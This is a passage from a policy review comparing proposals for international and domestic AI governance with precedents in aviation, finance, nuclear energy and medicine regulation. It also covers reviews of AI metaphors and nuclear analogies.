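2. A country puts the standard into its own law. A company that wants to train a model above the limit tells its national regulator about the training method, the data and the hardware. The company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the training took place on the declared hardware.
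3. The IAIO audits the regulator. It certifies the country if the law contains the rule and the regulator can reliably enforce it.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products if the AI in their supply chains came from an uncertified country. They may also stop exporting advanced chips to such a country.
5. In a stricter version, the IAIO certifies a country only if its law already contains these trade restrictions.

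Members of international agreements often prefer to leave the burden of punishing violators to others, and the last step addresses this weakness. If trade restrictions are part of every member's law, punishment happens by default and governments have to cooperate to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that the stricter version would take more political will to launch. The departure of a large market could also lead others to drop the restrictions.

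The design borrows its division of labour from aviation. ICAO audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to states. The US Federal Aviation Administration can ban the airlines of a country that falls short, and China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO standards.

Shipping rules put pressure on a country through its trading partners. Ports can detain ships from a country that fails to meet key IMO standards, and ships from compliant countries may face costly inspections if they use the non-compliant country's ports. The FATF judges results as well as laws. It assesses countries against 11 outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list, so a country can't pass by adopting a good law without providing the staff to enforce it.

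Trager and colleagues argue that the success of these systems suggests that a similar one for AI is feasible. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried many thousand times more passengers. Aircraft also became much better over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, airlines and airports. The share of countries that comply with the FATF's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but it is hard to measure whether criminals launder less money as a result.

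They also compare the IAIO with the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN on seven features, and only the IAIO gets full marks for enforcement. The IAEA gets partial marks because it refers violations to the UN Security Council. But the IAIO would also rely on others, since its members would impose the trade restrictions. Its advantage over the IAEA is that those members could act without waiting for a Council vote.

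### Where the borrowed parts may not fit AI

An airport can easily find out which country licensed an arriving airline, but a customs officer can't tell whether a chair's designer used an AI model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They mention timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from forest to shop, but a design can pass through many computers without leaving a comparable trail.

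The legal case is also weaker for such products. Trade law lets governments restrict imports to protect safety or security, and Trager and colleagues think this covers their scheme. They are less certain that it covers restrictions based on how a company made a product rather than what the product is.

A limit on computing power can become outdated as training gets more efficient. Suppose a company finds a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computing power. A model that used to take 2 × 10²⁴ operations now takes 2 × 10²³, so the company no longer needs a licence, though the model is just as capable. The IAIO should lower its limit, but first it has to learn about the improvement, and the company's home government may prefer not to report it in case rivals find out how it was done.

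Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new limit without explaining why, as intelligence services share findings with the IAEA without revealing their sources. They concede that an unexplained recommendation would persuade fewer states. Regulators could also estimate efficiency by comparing the computing power that companies use with their models' test scores, which would reveal less about the method.

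Letting each country inspect its own companies protects their secrets but makes the inspections less credible. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's, and doubted that people would put as much trust in a sign saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why some countries might ask the IAIO to monitor their companies directly. The remark applies even more to the United States and China, which would inspect their own leading companies and be the least likely to ask for outside help.

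Covering only civilian AI also leaves a gap. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence, because they expect arms control to take much longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that this gap could be large. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, similar exemptions recur across the other jurisdictions, and governments often don't publish the rules that apply instead. An auditor could therefore certify a country whose most dangerous projects are outside the regulator's authority. Civil aviation can tolerate a similar gap because a badly maintained fighter jet endangers few foreigners, but thieves could use a stolen military AI model anywhere.

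Trager and colleagues identify one more difference, which may be the most serious. The permanent members of the Security Council largely share interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge. Some might treat the IAIO's audits as a chance to learn what a rival's companies can do. The scheme could start with a group of friendly countries, but it would then have less influence on other countries.

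### The United Nations and Microsoft list the functions

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General's office set up an advisory body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries according to the OECD (2025). Its final report, *Governing AI for humanity*, appeared in September 2024 and makes seven recommendations. The report's order reflects the method of starting from the tasks. It covers the principles and functions of international governance first, then its proposals, and then institutional models. The proposals are grouped under four aims, which are common understanding, common ground, common benefits and coherent effort.

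The advisory body recommended "light institutional mechanisms" to complement existing efforts. The UN's actions since then fit the first three aims fairly well. The scientific panel serves common understanding, the Global Dialogue serves common ground, and the proposed global fund for AI would serve common benefits. Of the three, the panel has the most obvious precedent, the IPCC.

None of these three mechanisms could inspect a data centre or restrict the supply of chips. That made them easier to agree on, but by Ho and colleagues' ratings they omit the two functions that deal most directly with geopolitical risk. The UN report also represents a majority view, and members did not have to endorse every point.

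Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) grew out of a workshop that the company held in October 2023. Outside experts wrote its five case studies, on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and a group of financial bodies that includes the FATF and the Financial Stability Board. Microsoft wrote the opening chapter, which concludes that asking which institution AI governance should copy is less useful than asking which functions it needs. The chapter names four and matches them with precedents:

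- monitoring and managing global risks (the IAEA and the Financial Stability Board)
- setting standards and helping countries apply them consistently (ICAO, the IAEA and the financial bodies)
- building scientific consensus (the IPCC)
- widening access to AI (CERN and the IAEA)

The case studies show two ways of combining functions. The IAEA took on several over time, while in finance a network of separate bodies divides them up. Microsoft expects AI governance to look more like finance. The 2008 global financial crisis shows the danger of this arrangement. International standards for banks and against money laundering were already in place when it began, but governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for threats to the whole financial system only afterwards.

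Microsoft has an interest in the result because it sells AI and cloud computing around the world. One of the three outcomes it wants is "regulatory interoperability", or national rules that work together, which would lower its costs. Regulators may also have good reasons to want compatible rules. By 2024 the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU had set its threshold for extra duties ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

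Microsoft also proposes licences for firms that provide large amounts of computing power. These firms would have to know their customers, as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules. The licences would impose duties on Microsoft itself, but a large provider can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. Microsoft published a further study in 2025, on how other industries test their products.

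The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people contributed to several of them. Two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, sat on the UN advisory body in a personal capacity. The works' shared preference for functions over a single model may still be right, and others reached similar conclusions. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment observed that the search for a single institutional solution had faded because AI's challenges and the people involved were too varied. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* likens a central body modeled on the IAEA to an "international traffic cop" and prefers a network.

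In a network, rival bodies can also take up the same functions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) examines another emerging institution in a regime complex, a set of overlapping organisations with no single authority above them. Listing the functions does not settle which of these organisations should perform each one.

### Which precedent fits access for poorer countries?

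Access to advanced AI is a good test of the method because Microsoft names different precedents for it than Ho and colleagues do. Ho and colleagues would assign the task to their Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies. They cite Gavi, the similar Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel, and an Atomic Development Authority that governments discussed after the Second World War but never created. Microsoft cites CERN and the IAEA's technical assistance to its members.

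The table leaves out the Atomic Development Authority because it has no record to learn from. Neither source systematically lists the conditions in the third column, but they follow from how each body works.

| Precedent | How it gives access | What this depends on | Does the condition hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavi and the Global Fund | Donors pool money to pay for medicines or vaccines | A product that buyers can specify and clinics can deliver | Partly. Buyers can pay for the use of a model, but many places lack the infrastructure and training |
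| IAEA fuel reserve | The agency keeps fuel for countries whose normal supply fails | Reactors that can use the fuel, and material that inspectors can track | Only if the agency runs the model itself, because a country could copy the weights |
| IAEA technical assistance | Countries get help with civilian uses and accept safeguards in return | Help that the agency can withhold, and promises it can check | The agency could withhold help, but checking the promises may be hard |
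| CERN | Members pay for shared equipment according to their income and publish the results | Members with money and scientists, and results that are safe to publish | Rarely in the poorest countries, and not for dangerous models |

CERN is the weakest match. Most of its members are European countries that already had strong physics departments, and it helps scientists who can use its equipment. A shared AI laboratory on this model would suit middle-income countries better than the poorest ones.

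Gavi looks like a more promising precedent for everyday uses of AI. Suppose a health ministry wants a model that answers nurses' questions in a language that commercial models handle badly. Donors could promise to pay for ten million answers if a developer builds a model that passes an accuracy test. Gavi makes similar commitments to vaccine manufacturers, giving them a reason to develop products for customers who couldn't otherwise pay. The developer would keep the weights, so the ministry could use the model but nobody in the country could copy it.

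Some of the conditions behind Gavi's success would still be missing. The clinics would need electricity, an Internet connection and staff who could recognise a wrong answer. Ho and colleagues consider such obstacles much deeper than the lack of access, and doubt that the Collaborative would be a better use of money than other development programmes. A vaccine also keeps protecting a patient if its manufacturer closes, but a model that runs on a company's computers stops working when the company withdraws it.

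A reserve like the IAEA's could protect countries against that risk. The agency would keep a copy of a model and run it for any country that lost its normal supplier. But it would need enough computing power to do so and enough security to keep thieves away from the weights. Nuclear fuel is easier to keep safe, because a thief can't copy it.

Ho and colleagues also give the Collaborative the more ambitious purpose of putting cutting-edge AI under the control of a broad coalition of states. Countries would get access in return for accepting rules, and the coalition could use its systems to repair security flaws or detect disinformation. Gavi isn't a useful precedent for this purpose, because its vaccines aren't useful as weapons. Ho and colleagues recognise that a system that can defend against dangerous AI could itself be dangerous. They suggest excluding states likely to use it for non-peaceful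 purposes, so some poorer countries might lose access for reasons unrelated to their needs.

The choice of tasks also affects the result. Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), two civil-society organisations, criticise earlier work for not assessing how institutional models would perform on human rights. Ho and colleagues' four aims don't include protecting human rights. By those aims alone, a programme that gave AI to many governments could count as a success even if some of them used it to watch their critics. A usage contract could forbid such surveillance, and the supplier could cut off a government that broke the terms. But the supplier could also cut off a government for commercial or political reasons, so poorer countries would want a say in who decides.

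## What do studies of civilian technologies and regulated industries recommend?

Trager and colleagues' proposed certification scheme relies on national regulators to license powerful models. Governments already license medicines, banks and aircraft, so an AI regulator would have domestic precedents for deciding what to test and what to do about a bad result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation, studied such precedents in 2024, and Microsoft did so in 2025. Both recommend testing models before and after release, but they disagree about how much power a regulator should have over AI companies.

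### Eight industries and their tests

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a summary from June 2025, draws on case studies by outside experts whom the company brought together in December 2024. The choice of industries grew out of its earlier work on global institutions. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), Amanda Craig Deckard, a public policy director at the company, says that people at roundtables around the world asked why that work had left out pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity. Her team also added genome editing and nanoscience, the study of extremely small structures and particles, because, like AI, both have many uses.

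The summary opens with four questions about AI: what to evaluate, who should do it and when, which measurements to use, and how to know whether the results are reliable. Microsoft compares the industries mainly by how strict their tests are and what the results are for, and doesn't present the case studies as answers to the same set of questions.

| Approach to testing | Industries | Main difficulty |
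|---|---|---|
| Strict tests before release | Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals | The tests cost a lot and adapt slowly |
| Tests that inform decisions about changing risks | Cybersecurity, bank stress tests | The risks depend on a complex environment outside the thing tested |
| Tests suited to each application | Genome editing, nanoscience | Experts struggle to set risk limits before they know the use |

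In the final episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard contrasts medicines with software. Drug companies must run trials before they can sell a medicine, but they don't always carry out the follow-up studies that regulators require, because they already have approval and regulators have few staff to enforce the requirement. Software companies face fewer tests before release, and some pay outside researchers who report security flaws. Deckard suspects that these payments became important because there was less testing beforehand. If so, a government that concentrates on testing AI before release could unintentionally end up with weak monitoring afterwards.

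Microsoft wants finished products tested as well as the underlying models, and its main evidence comes from genome editing and nanoscience. The danger from a nanoparticle depends on whether it is in a medicine, a phone or a building material. Similarly, a language model poses different risks when it drafts emails than when it advises nurses. The comparison is less useful for the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing, too early for any product test to prevent them.

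The company also wants evaluators to define precisely what they measure, follow common technical standards and explain what their results mean for decisions about risk. These requirements are sensible, partly because common standards would let small firms use tests they couldn't afford to develop.

Microsoft's commercial interest shows more in the question the series asks, how to test AI, than in the answers. Microsoft acknowledges on the series' web page that the research has helped shape its contributions to public policy discussions. Craig Deckard wants testing to build trust so that more organisations adopt AI, and worries about constraining innovation. The outside experts wrote their own case studies, and some describe strong regulators. But a study of how to test AI can easily leave out who may block a release and who compensates people when a test misses something.

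### An independent institute asks about power

Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, compare how Britain regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. They commissioned specialists to answer the same five questions about each:

- What is regulation meant to achieve?
- Which mechanisms do regulators use?
- How has regulation produced public benefits?
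- Who along the supply chain bears the liability and the cost of compliance?
- How have restrictions affected research and the size of the market?

The specialists and the institute drew on 28 interviews, three roundtables and existing research. Smakman and Davies, like Vermeer, picked cases that people already mention in debates about AI, but they also wanted the cases to differ in age, aims and institutions. They describe their findings as partial because they studied only three regimes.

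These studies recommend independent regulators with legal powers and enough money to use them. Companies can contribute to the tests, as drug companies do when they help develop measures for clinical trials, but the regulator should have the final say. Microsoft wants model developers, product makers and governments to advance the science and standards together. Developers know their models best, so a regulator should not ignore them, but the institute worries that a company could also steer the tests towards what its model does well.

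Both studies discuss bank stress tests, in which supervisors imagine several bad events happening at once and estimate whether each bank would survive. Microsoft emphasises that these tests can produce useful information about risk without being used mainly to trigger enforcement. Smakman and Davies add that poor results can lead to demands that a bank hold more capital to absorb losses.

An AI version might examine what would happen if a model used by most hospitals failed for a week. The results would be useful on their own, but a hospital with a tight budget might not pay for a backup unless someone could require it to. The power to act on the results is therefore an important part of the precedent.

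The studies also draw different lessons from regulatory history. Microsoft's experts agreed that early choices are hard to scale down or undo, which is a reason to be careful about strict rules. Smakman and Davies think governments should start early and revise as they learn. British banks largely regulated themselves until 1979, and rules stayed light until the financial crisis of 2007–8 led to new regulators and stricter requirements. The American medicines regulator has partly loosened its rules over the last 20 years, according to a political scientist in Microsoft's own series. So governments can revise early choices, but these revisions took many years or a crisis. AI changes faster than that, so it is important to let regulators update their tests without waiting for new legislation, as Smakman and Davies recommend.

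Governments increasingly tell regulators to promote innovation or competitiveness as well as safety. More contentiously, Smakman and Davies warn that this can compromise safety without much public benefit. They report that two-thirds of medicines approved through faster routes do no better than available alternatives, and that these medicines have more safety problems and withdrawals.

The figure would be more informative alongside the same figure for medicines that went through ordinary review. Growth objectives aren't the only cause of fast approval, because patients with few treatments also press for it. Parliament made the British medicines regulator's duty to industry explicit in 2021 and gave the main financial regulators a competitiveness objective in 2023, so there was little time to observe the effects by 2024. The interviewees' worry about conflicting duties is reasonable, but there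 is limited evidence that such duties have already made regulators worse.

Smakman and Davies also think Britain would gain little from weaker AI rules than its larger neighbours. Drug companies design their trials to satisfy the American and European regulators because those markets are large, so a lower British standard wouldn't save them much. Similarly, an AI company that wants to sell in the European Union has to meet EU rules whatever Britain requires. The argument is weaker for a company that serves only British customers.

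### Redress, carbon budgets and voluntary rules

Microsoft's summary contains no plan for people whom AI has harmed. Smakman and Davies suggest an ombudsman like the one for British financial services, which settles consumers' complaints free of charge. They also point to rules that let financial regulators fine or suspend individual senior managers. Similar rules might make an AI executive more careful about approving a risky release.

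An ombudsman would work best for someone with a specific complaint, such as a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system. Fault is harder to prove in medicine. Every drug harms some patients, so an injured patient in Britain has little chance of winning a claim. After the thalidomide and contaminated blood scandals, Britain set up schemes that compensated victims without requiring them to prove fault. But such schemes appear only after a scandal attracts enough attention, so they offer little help to someone with an unusual injury.

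Carbon regulation is the least obvious of the institute's precedents. The Climate Change Act 2008 binds the government rather than companies. Parliament sets a limit on national emissions for each five-year period, and an independent committee reports every year on progress. The government faces no penalty for missing a target, but campaigners have taken it to court and sometimes forced it to revise its plans.

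Smakman and Davies see a parallel with harms that many AI systems cause together, such as the pollution of public information. A carbon budget works because emissions can be added up in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable unit for misinformation. The committee would be easier to copy than the budget. An AI version could publish separate measures of AI's effects on fraud, jobs or news, and the government could have a legal duty to respond.

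The institute concludes that voluntary schemes are no substitute for public oversight. Britain's non-binding emissions targets had little effect before 2008, and light regulation of banks had bad results. Soft law, meaning rules without legal force, has worked better in some other cases. In their survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos summarise a review of soft law cases by Gutierrez and colleagues. The more successful cases include ICANN, which coordinates Internet domain names; the Asilomar guidelines; guidelines for stem cell research; a consortium of gene synthesis companies; and risk policies at the chemical firms BASF and DuPont. The less encouraging cases include UNESCO's declarations on genetics and bioethics, forestry standards and a certificate for green buildings.

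Several of the successes came from groups that wrote rules for their own work. That may explain why members followed them, but it also makes success easier, since a company is unlikely to write a code that would ruin its business. The British cases show what can happen when following a voluntary rule is expensive. AI developers may accept common reporting formats without a law, but getting them to follow a voluntary rule that delays a profitable model would be much harder.

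### Taking a model through a medicine's approval

Both studies examine medicine more closely than any other precedent. A company that wants to sell a new drug in Britain usually begins with small trials in healthy volunteers to look for harmful effects. It then gives the drug to patients with the disease and often compares them with patients who don't receive it. Large randomised trials, which assign patients to groups by chance, test whether the drug works and how safe it is. The drug normally advances only if the results of each stage meet thresholds that the company or regulator set beforehand.

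The regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. A separate body judges whether the health service should pay for it. The table compares this process with the release of a general-purpose model.

| | Medicine | General-purpose model | Does the method transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Approval covers a disease, a dose and a way of taking the drug | Users choose the tasks | Yes, for a product with one stated purpose |
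| Measurable endpoint | Survival, or a substitute such as tumour size | Test scores and behaviour, rarely effects on people | Partly, if researchers check the scores against real effects |
| Fixed product | A modified molecule needs new authorisation | Developers often update the model | Poorly; medical devices are a closer match |
| Monitoring after release | Reports of side effects and follow-up studies | Developers can observe models that they host | Yes, except for copies that others run |

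The defined use matters because it determines what counts as success for the regulator. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist cited above on American deregulation, explains in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* that regulators approve a drug for a specific disease, called its indication. The company can add more indications as it gathers evidence.

An AI regulator could copy this by, for example, approving a model for summarising hospital records and requiring separate evidence before the same product could recommend treatments. This wouldn't work for a general chatbot, because patients can't change what a drug does, whereas a chatbot's users change its task with every question.

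The hospital product would also have measurable endpoints, such as how often it leaves an allergy out of a summary. Evaluators of general models usually measure a substitute for the harm they care about. They might count how often a model refuses to help with a fraudulent email and assume that more refusals mean less fraud.

Drug regulators use substitutes too. Tumour shrinkage can be measured sooner than survival, but its value depends on how well it predicts survival. Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft, says substitutes are perhaps the default in AI evaluation because few researchers study long-term effects. A fraud test would be more convincing if someone later compared its scores with the amount of fraud committed using each model.

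Drug regulators also consider benefits and harms together, and this practice transfers well to AI. A model that refuses every medical question will never give dangerous medical advice, but it can't help a patient who needs to know when to call a doctor. Atalla criticises evaluations that treat safety and usefulness separately, and he wants developers to measure how often models block harmless answers.

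### Rare failures and changing products

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If each of *n* independent tests has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that the reaction's true rate is below about one in 1,000.

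Suppose a model has 100 million conversations a day and gives a seriously harmful answer in one of every million, or 100 a day. Testers would need about three million conversations without such an answer to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in a million. Running that many tests on computers is far easier than recruiting three million patients for a drug trial.

The calculation works only if the test conversations resemble those that users will have. Nobody knows before release exactly what people will ask, and someone who wants to misuse the model will look for questions the testers missed. Testing in stages would help with ordinary use. A developer could release the model to a small group, study what they ask, and expand access only if the results meet thresholds set in advance. The developer would still need specialists to test for deliberate misuse by trying to break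 the safeguards.

Long trials also suit a product that stays the same. Atalla says AI evaluation has no equivalent of the large final trials for medicines, which can last for years, and he doesn't think individual models can wait that long. He suggests running long studies in the background, so that society notices slow harms sooner than it did with social media. Developers would probably have replaced the models by the time the studies ended, but the results would still be valuable if the harm came from something that persists from one model to the next, such as people relying on a chatbot instead of a doctor.

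Medical devices offer a better precedent for updates. Timo Minssen, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, notes in the same series that the American regulator has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Some can change after approval, so he wants continuous testing and quick communication between developers and regulators. New evidence could move a device into a lower or higher risk category. For a general model, the hard part would be deciding which updates need a full new test, because a small technical change could alter its behaviour unexpectedly.

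### After release, and before it

Medicine's record on monitoring is discouraging. British doctors and patients can report side effects online, but Smakman and Davies cite an estimate that about 90% go unreported. A study of European cancer medicines found that companies did not complete 47% of required follow-up work on time. Regulators can withdraw a drug's approval, but only after they learn of a problem.

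An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers could do better, because it can record how people use the model and detect some dangerous requests at once. But it can't see everything that happens afterwards. Its logs might include a request for a persuasive letter but no sign that someone used the letter to cheat a pensioner. The developer also has a commercial reason to conclude from ambiguous evidence that no harm was done. Regulators would therefore need access to the developer's records, as well as reports from victims. They would need other sources for models that people run on their own machines.

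The power to refuse approval may be the part of medicine regulation that transfers best to AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Benamouzig and Carpenter describe drug approval as a set of minimum experiments combined with a possible government veto. Companies can't earn money from a new medicine until they have done the experiments. Carpenter thinks that without the veto there would be fewer randomised trials, and the remaining evidence would probably be less rigorous.

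This is good evidence against waiting to regulate AI until more is known. Smakman and Davies argue that governments often get their evidence about a technology by regulating it. They are replying to Rishi Sunak, who said in 2023, when he was Britain's prime minister, that the country shouldn't rush to write laws for a technology it didn't fully understand. The history of medicines supports Smakman and Davies, and some of the best support comes from the experts Microsoft commissioned.

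A regulator's veto can favor large companies. Small drug developers often sell their discoveries to large companies that can afford the trials and know how to deal with regulators, and expensive AI tests could lead small AI developers to do the same. A regulator could reduce this effect by requiring less evidence for low-risk products and providing shared testing facilities, though a small company with a model that could be dangerous should still have to prove that the model is safe.

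A veto on sales also doesn't prevent harm during development. Drug regulators control how companies test medicines as well as whether they can sell them. An AI regulator could require developers to isolate powerful models during tests and stop an experiment if the isolation fails. Unlike approval for a particular use, these rules could apply before anyone knows what the finished model will be for.

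## What do reviews of AI analogies show about their effect on policy?

Comparing an AI model with a medicine is a first step towards treating the model as a product. In *AI is Like…*, his 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas argues that such descriptions influence policy at every stage, from what engineers invent to how judges rule. He gives many examples, but few show how much difference the description made.

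### Fifty-five descriptions in five groups

Maas collected descriptions of AI that experts, policymakers and the public have used, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers. He counts 55, although his table has 56 rows. He uses "analogy" and "metaphor" interchangeably for any framing that describes AI by referring to something else the speaker considers comparable. He gives no search method and calls the list non-exhaustive, so it can't show how common any description is.

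| What the description is about | Entries | Examples, with what each emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | 13 | *Field of science*: openness and sound research methods. *IT product*: procurement and product safety rules. *Black box*: decisions that nobody can explain or answer for |
| How it works | 9 | *Foundation model*: errors that spread to everything built on the model, and the developer's liability. *Stochastic parrot* (a mimic without understanding): bias and fundamental limits |
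| How people relate to it | 10 | *Animal*: who is liable for its actions, and whether it deserves protection from abuse. *Frontier*: danger and opportunity in a place with little oversight |
| What people use it for | 15 | *Judge*: due process and bias. *Strategic asset, like nuclear weapons*: races between states and proliferation. *The new electricity*: use throughout the economy, and inequality |
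| What its side effects are | 9 | *Environmental pollutant*: the energy that training consumes. *Algorithmic black swan*: preparation for rare disasters that markets won't prevent |

Some of these are hardly analogies. Training AI models, for example, does use a lot of energy. But even a literal description leaves things out. Calling AI a "black box" draws attention to the lack of explanations but, as Maas points out, it can also make the technology seem unalterable and so hide the human choices behind it. "The new electricity" and "nuclear weapons" both pick out real properties of AI, but the first suggests that AI should be spread widely and the second that it should be restricted.

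### Five stages, with uneven evidence

Maas thinks metaphors first affect what people invent. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. He also cites the Soviet Union, where an anti-American campaign in the early 1950s condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, researchers came to see computers only as tools, and the Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But the same campaign attacked genetics and linguistics, so politics may explain the delay better than the metaphor does.

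The second stage is academic research on a technology's effects, where the evidence is thinnest. Maas gives one example, the comparison between software code and legal texts, which may have encouraged legal scholars to study how code affects society.

Framings can also determine which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines emphasised the gruesome injuries and won bans. A similar approach has been less effective in the campaign against "killer robots", so vivid language is evidently not enough. The injuries from landmines were also real, which makes the landmine ban weak evidence that metaphors influence policy.

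Once governments start making policy, a framing can favour some solutions over others. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates about nanotechnology. For over a decade, the American military described the Internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this description expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. This is one of his stronger examples because it identifies a specific institution that resulted, though the military had other reasons to want one.

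The evidence is best for the last stage, legislation and court cases, because lawyers argue openly about analogies and judges give reasons. In the mid-2000s, for example, American courts in censorship cases tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials. Most of Maas's AI cases were still undecided when he wrote. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared a model to an "art inspector" who measures pictures without keeping them, which would make a copyright violation less likely.

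Another dispute concerns Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot that resembles a search engine might share some of this protection, while one that counts as a creator of content would not. The Supreme Court took two cases in 2023 that could have clarified how the law applies to algorithmic recommendations, but it avoided the question. Maas therefore shows how much money could depend on an analogy, but not that an analogy decided a case.

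### Can one word change a policy preference?

Maas's main experimental evidence is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), participants read a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it, but both gave the same statistics. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version were more likely to propose reducing poverty and improving education. Changing a single word was enough to produce a difference, though participants attributed their answers to the statistics.

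In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments with better controls. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and removed other suggestive phrases from some of the texts. In two experiments, they also asked participants for their preferences before giving them anything to read. The metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever version they saw. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a slight effect, so they made the fourth large enough to detect one.

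The original researchers later reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that they had replicated their results with new data. The question remains open, but any effect is probably modest. Maas acknowledges that even readers of the virus version preferred law-and-order policies, though by a smaller majority. A volunteer who reads one paragraph about an imaginary city also has much less information than a legislator who hears from officials and lobbyists for months.

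Newer research on AI has mostly measured attitudes. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), an overview of dozens of studies, includes one that collected more than 12,000 metaphors from Americans over 12 months. People whose metaphors made AI seem warm and competent trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it. The overview cites this as evidence that metaphors can manipulate trust, but people who already trust AI may choose warmer metaphors. Another study found bland metaphors such as "journey" and "tool" in the language around the EU's AI Act, but it didn't show that different words would have led to different rules.

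### Questioning metaphors instead of ranking them

Instead of looking for the best metaphor, Maas wants policymakers to question the ones they already use. His questions come down to these:

- Which metaphors does the discussion rely on, and which features of AI do they pick out?
- Which other metaphors would suit the same features?
- What do the metaphors hide, and what are the consequences?
- Which coalitions, policies and regulators does each metaphor favour?

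For example, analogies can affect views on whether a developer should publish a model that criminals could misuse. People who think of AI as a science tend to favour publication, because scientists share their findings. People who think of it as a cybersecurity problem may agree, because disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders fix it. But Maas points out that the cybersecurity comparison hides how much harder it is to "patch" the social weaknesses that AI might exploit than to patch software. Maas's questions lead readers to consider whether defenders could respond in time, which is more useful than deciding whether AI is more like science or cybersecurity.

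He applies the same caution to legal definitions, which may look neutral but can stop matching the danger they were meant to cover. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, for example, but a later Soviet system could put them in space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. American export controls in the 1990s used thresholds for "high-performance computers" that took too little account of how fast computers improve.

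Maas goes too far, however, when he claims that a metaphor can't be wrong. He himself warns that metaphors can attribute features to a technology that it doesn't have. If an image generator doesn't store copies of its training pictures, calling it a "collage tool" misstates a fact that matters in court. His questions also can't settle a policy by themselves, because two officials could answer all of them carefully and still disagree about whether defenders would respond in time.

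### Forty-three works on one precedent

Hatz examines the analogy between AI and nuclear technology in more depth than Maas, who covers many analogies briefly. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that combine AI with nuclear terms, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that focused on AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation, or argued only for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 works fall into four problem areas.

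Researchers who have studied early nuclear technology disagree about the value of secrecy. Grace finds that Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Ord is more sceptical because Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build powerful systems, since rivals would be close behind even with wartime security. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation requires. They also find that the shock of the atomic bomb made radical proposals such as the Baruch Plan respectable for a few years.

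The works on international security borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a war that would destroy both. In their version, states threaten to attack the infrastructure that superintelligent AI needs, to deter one another from using it to seek dominance. Stafford and colleagues combine features of an arms race and a patent race, and find that investment in safety can increase overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

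The works on international institutions mostly discuss the IAEA, and most stress its limits as a model. Baker is more hopeful. He argues that verification could become about as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

Hatz finds that the works on domestic safety regulation are the most optimistic. Trout examines nuclear liability law, which often makes a plant's operator responsible for accidents, limits the amount it must pay and requires insurance. Ortega wants AI developers to decide beforehand which incidents they will report.

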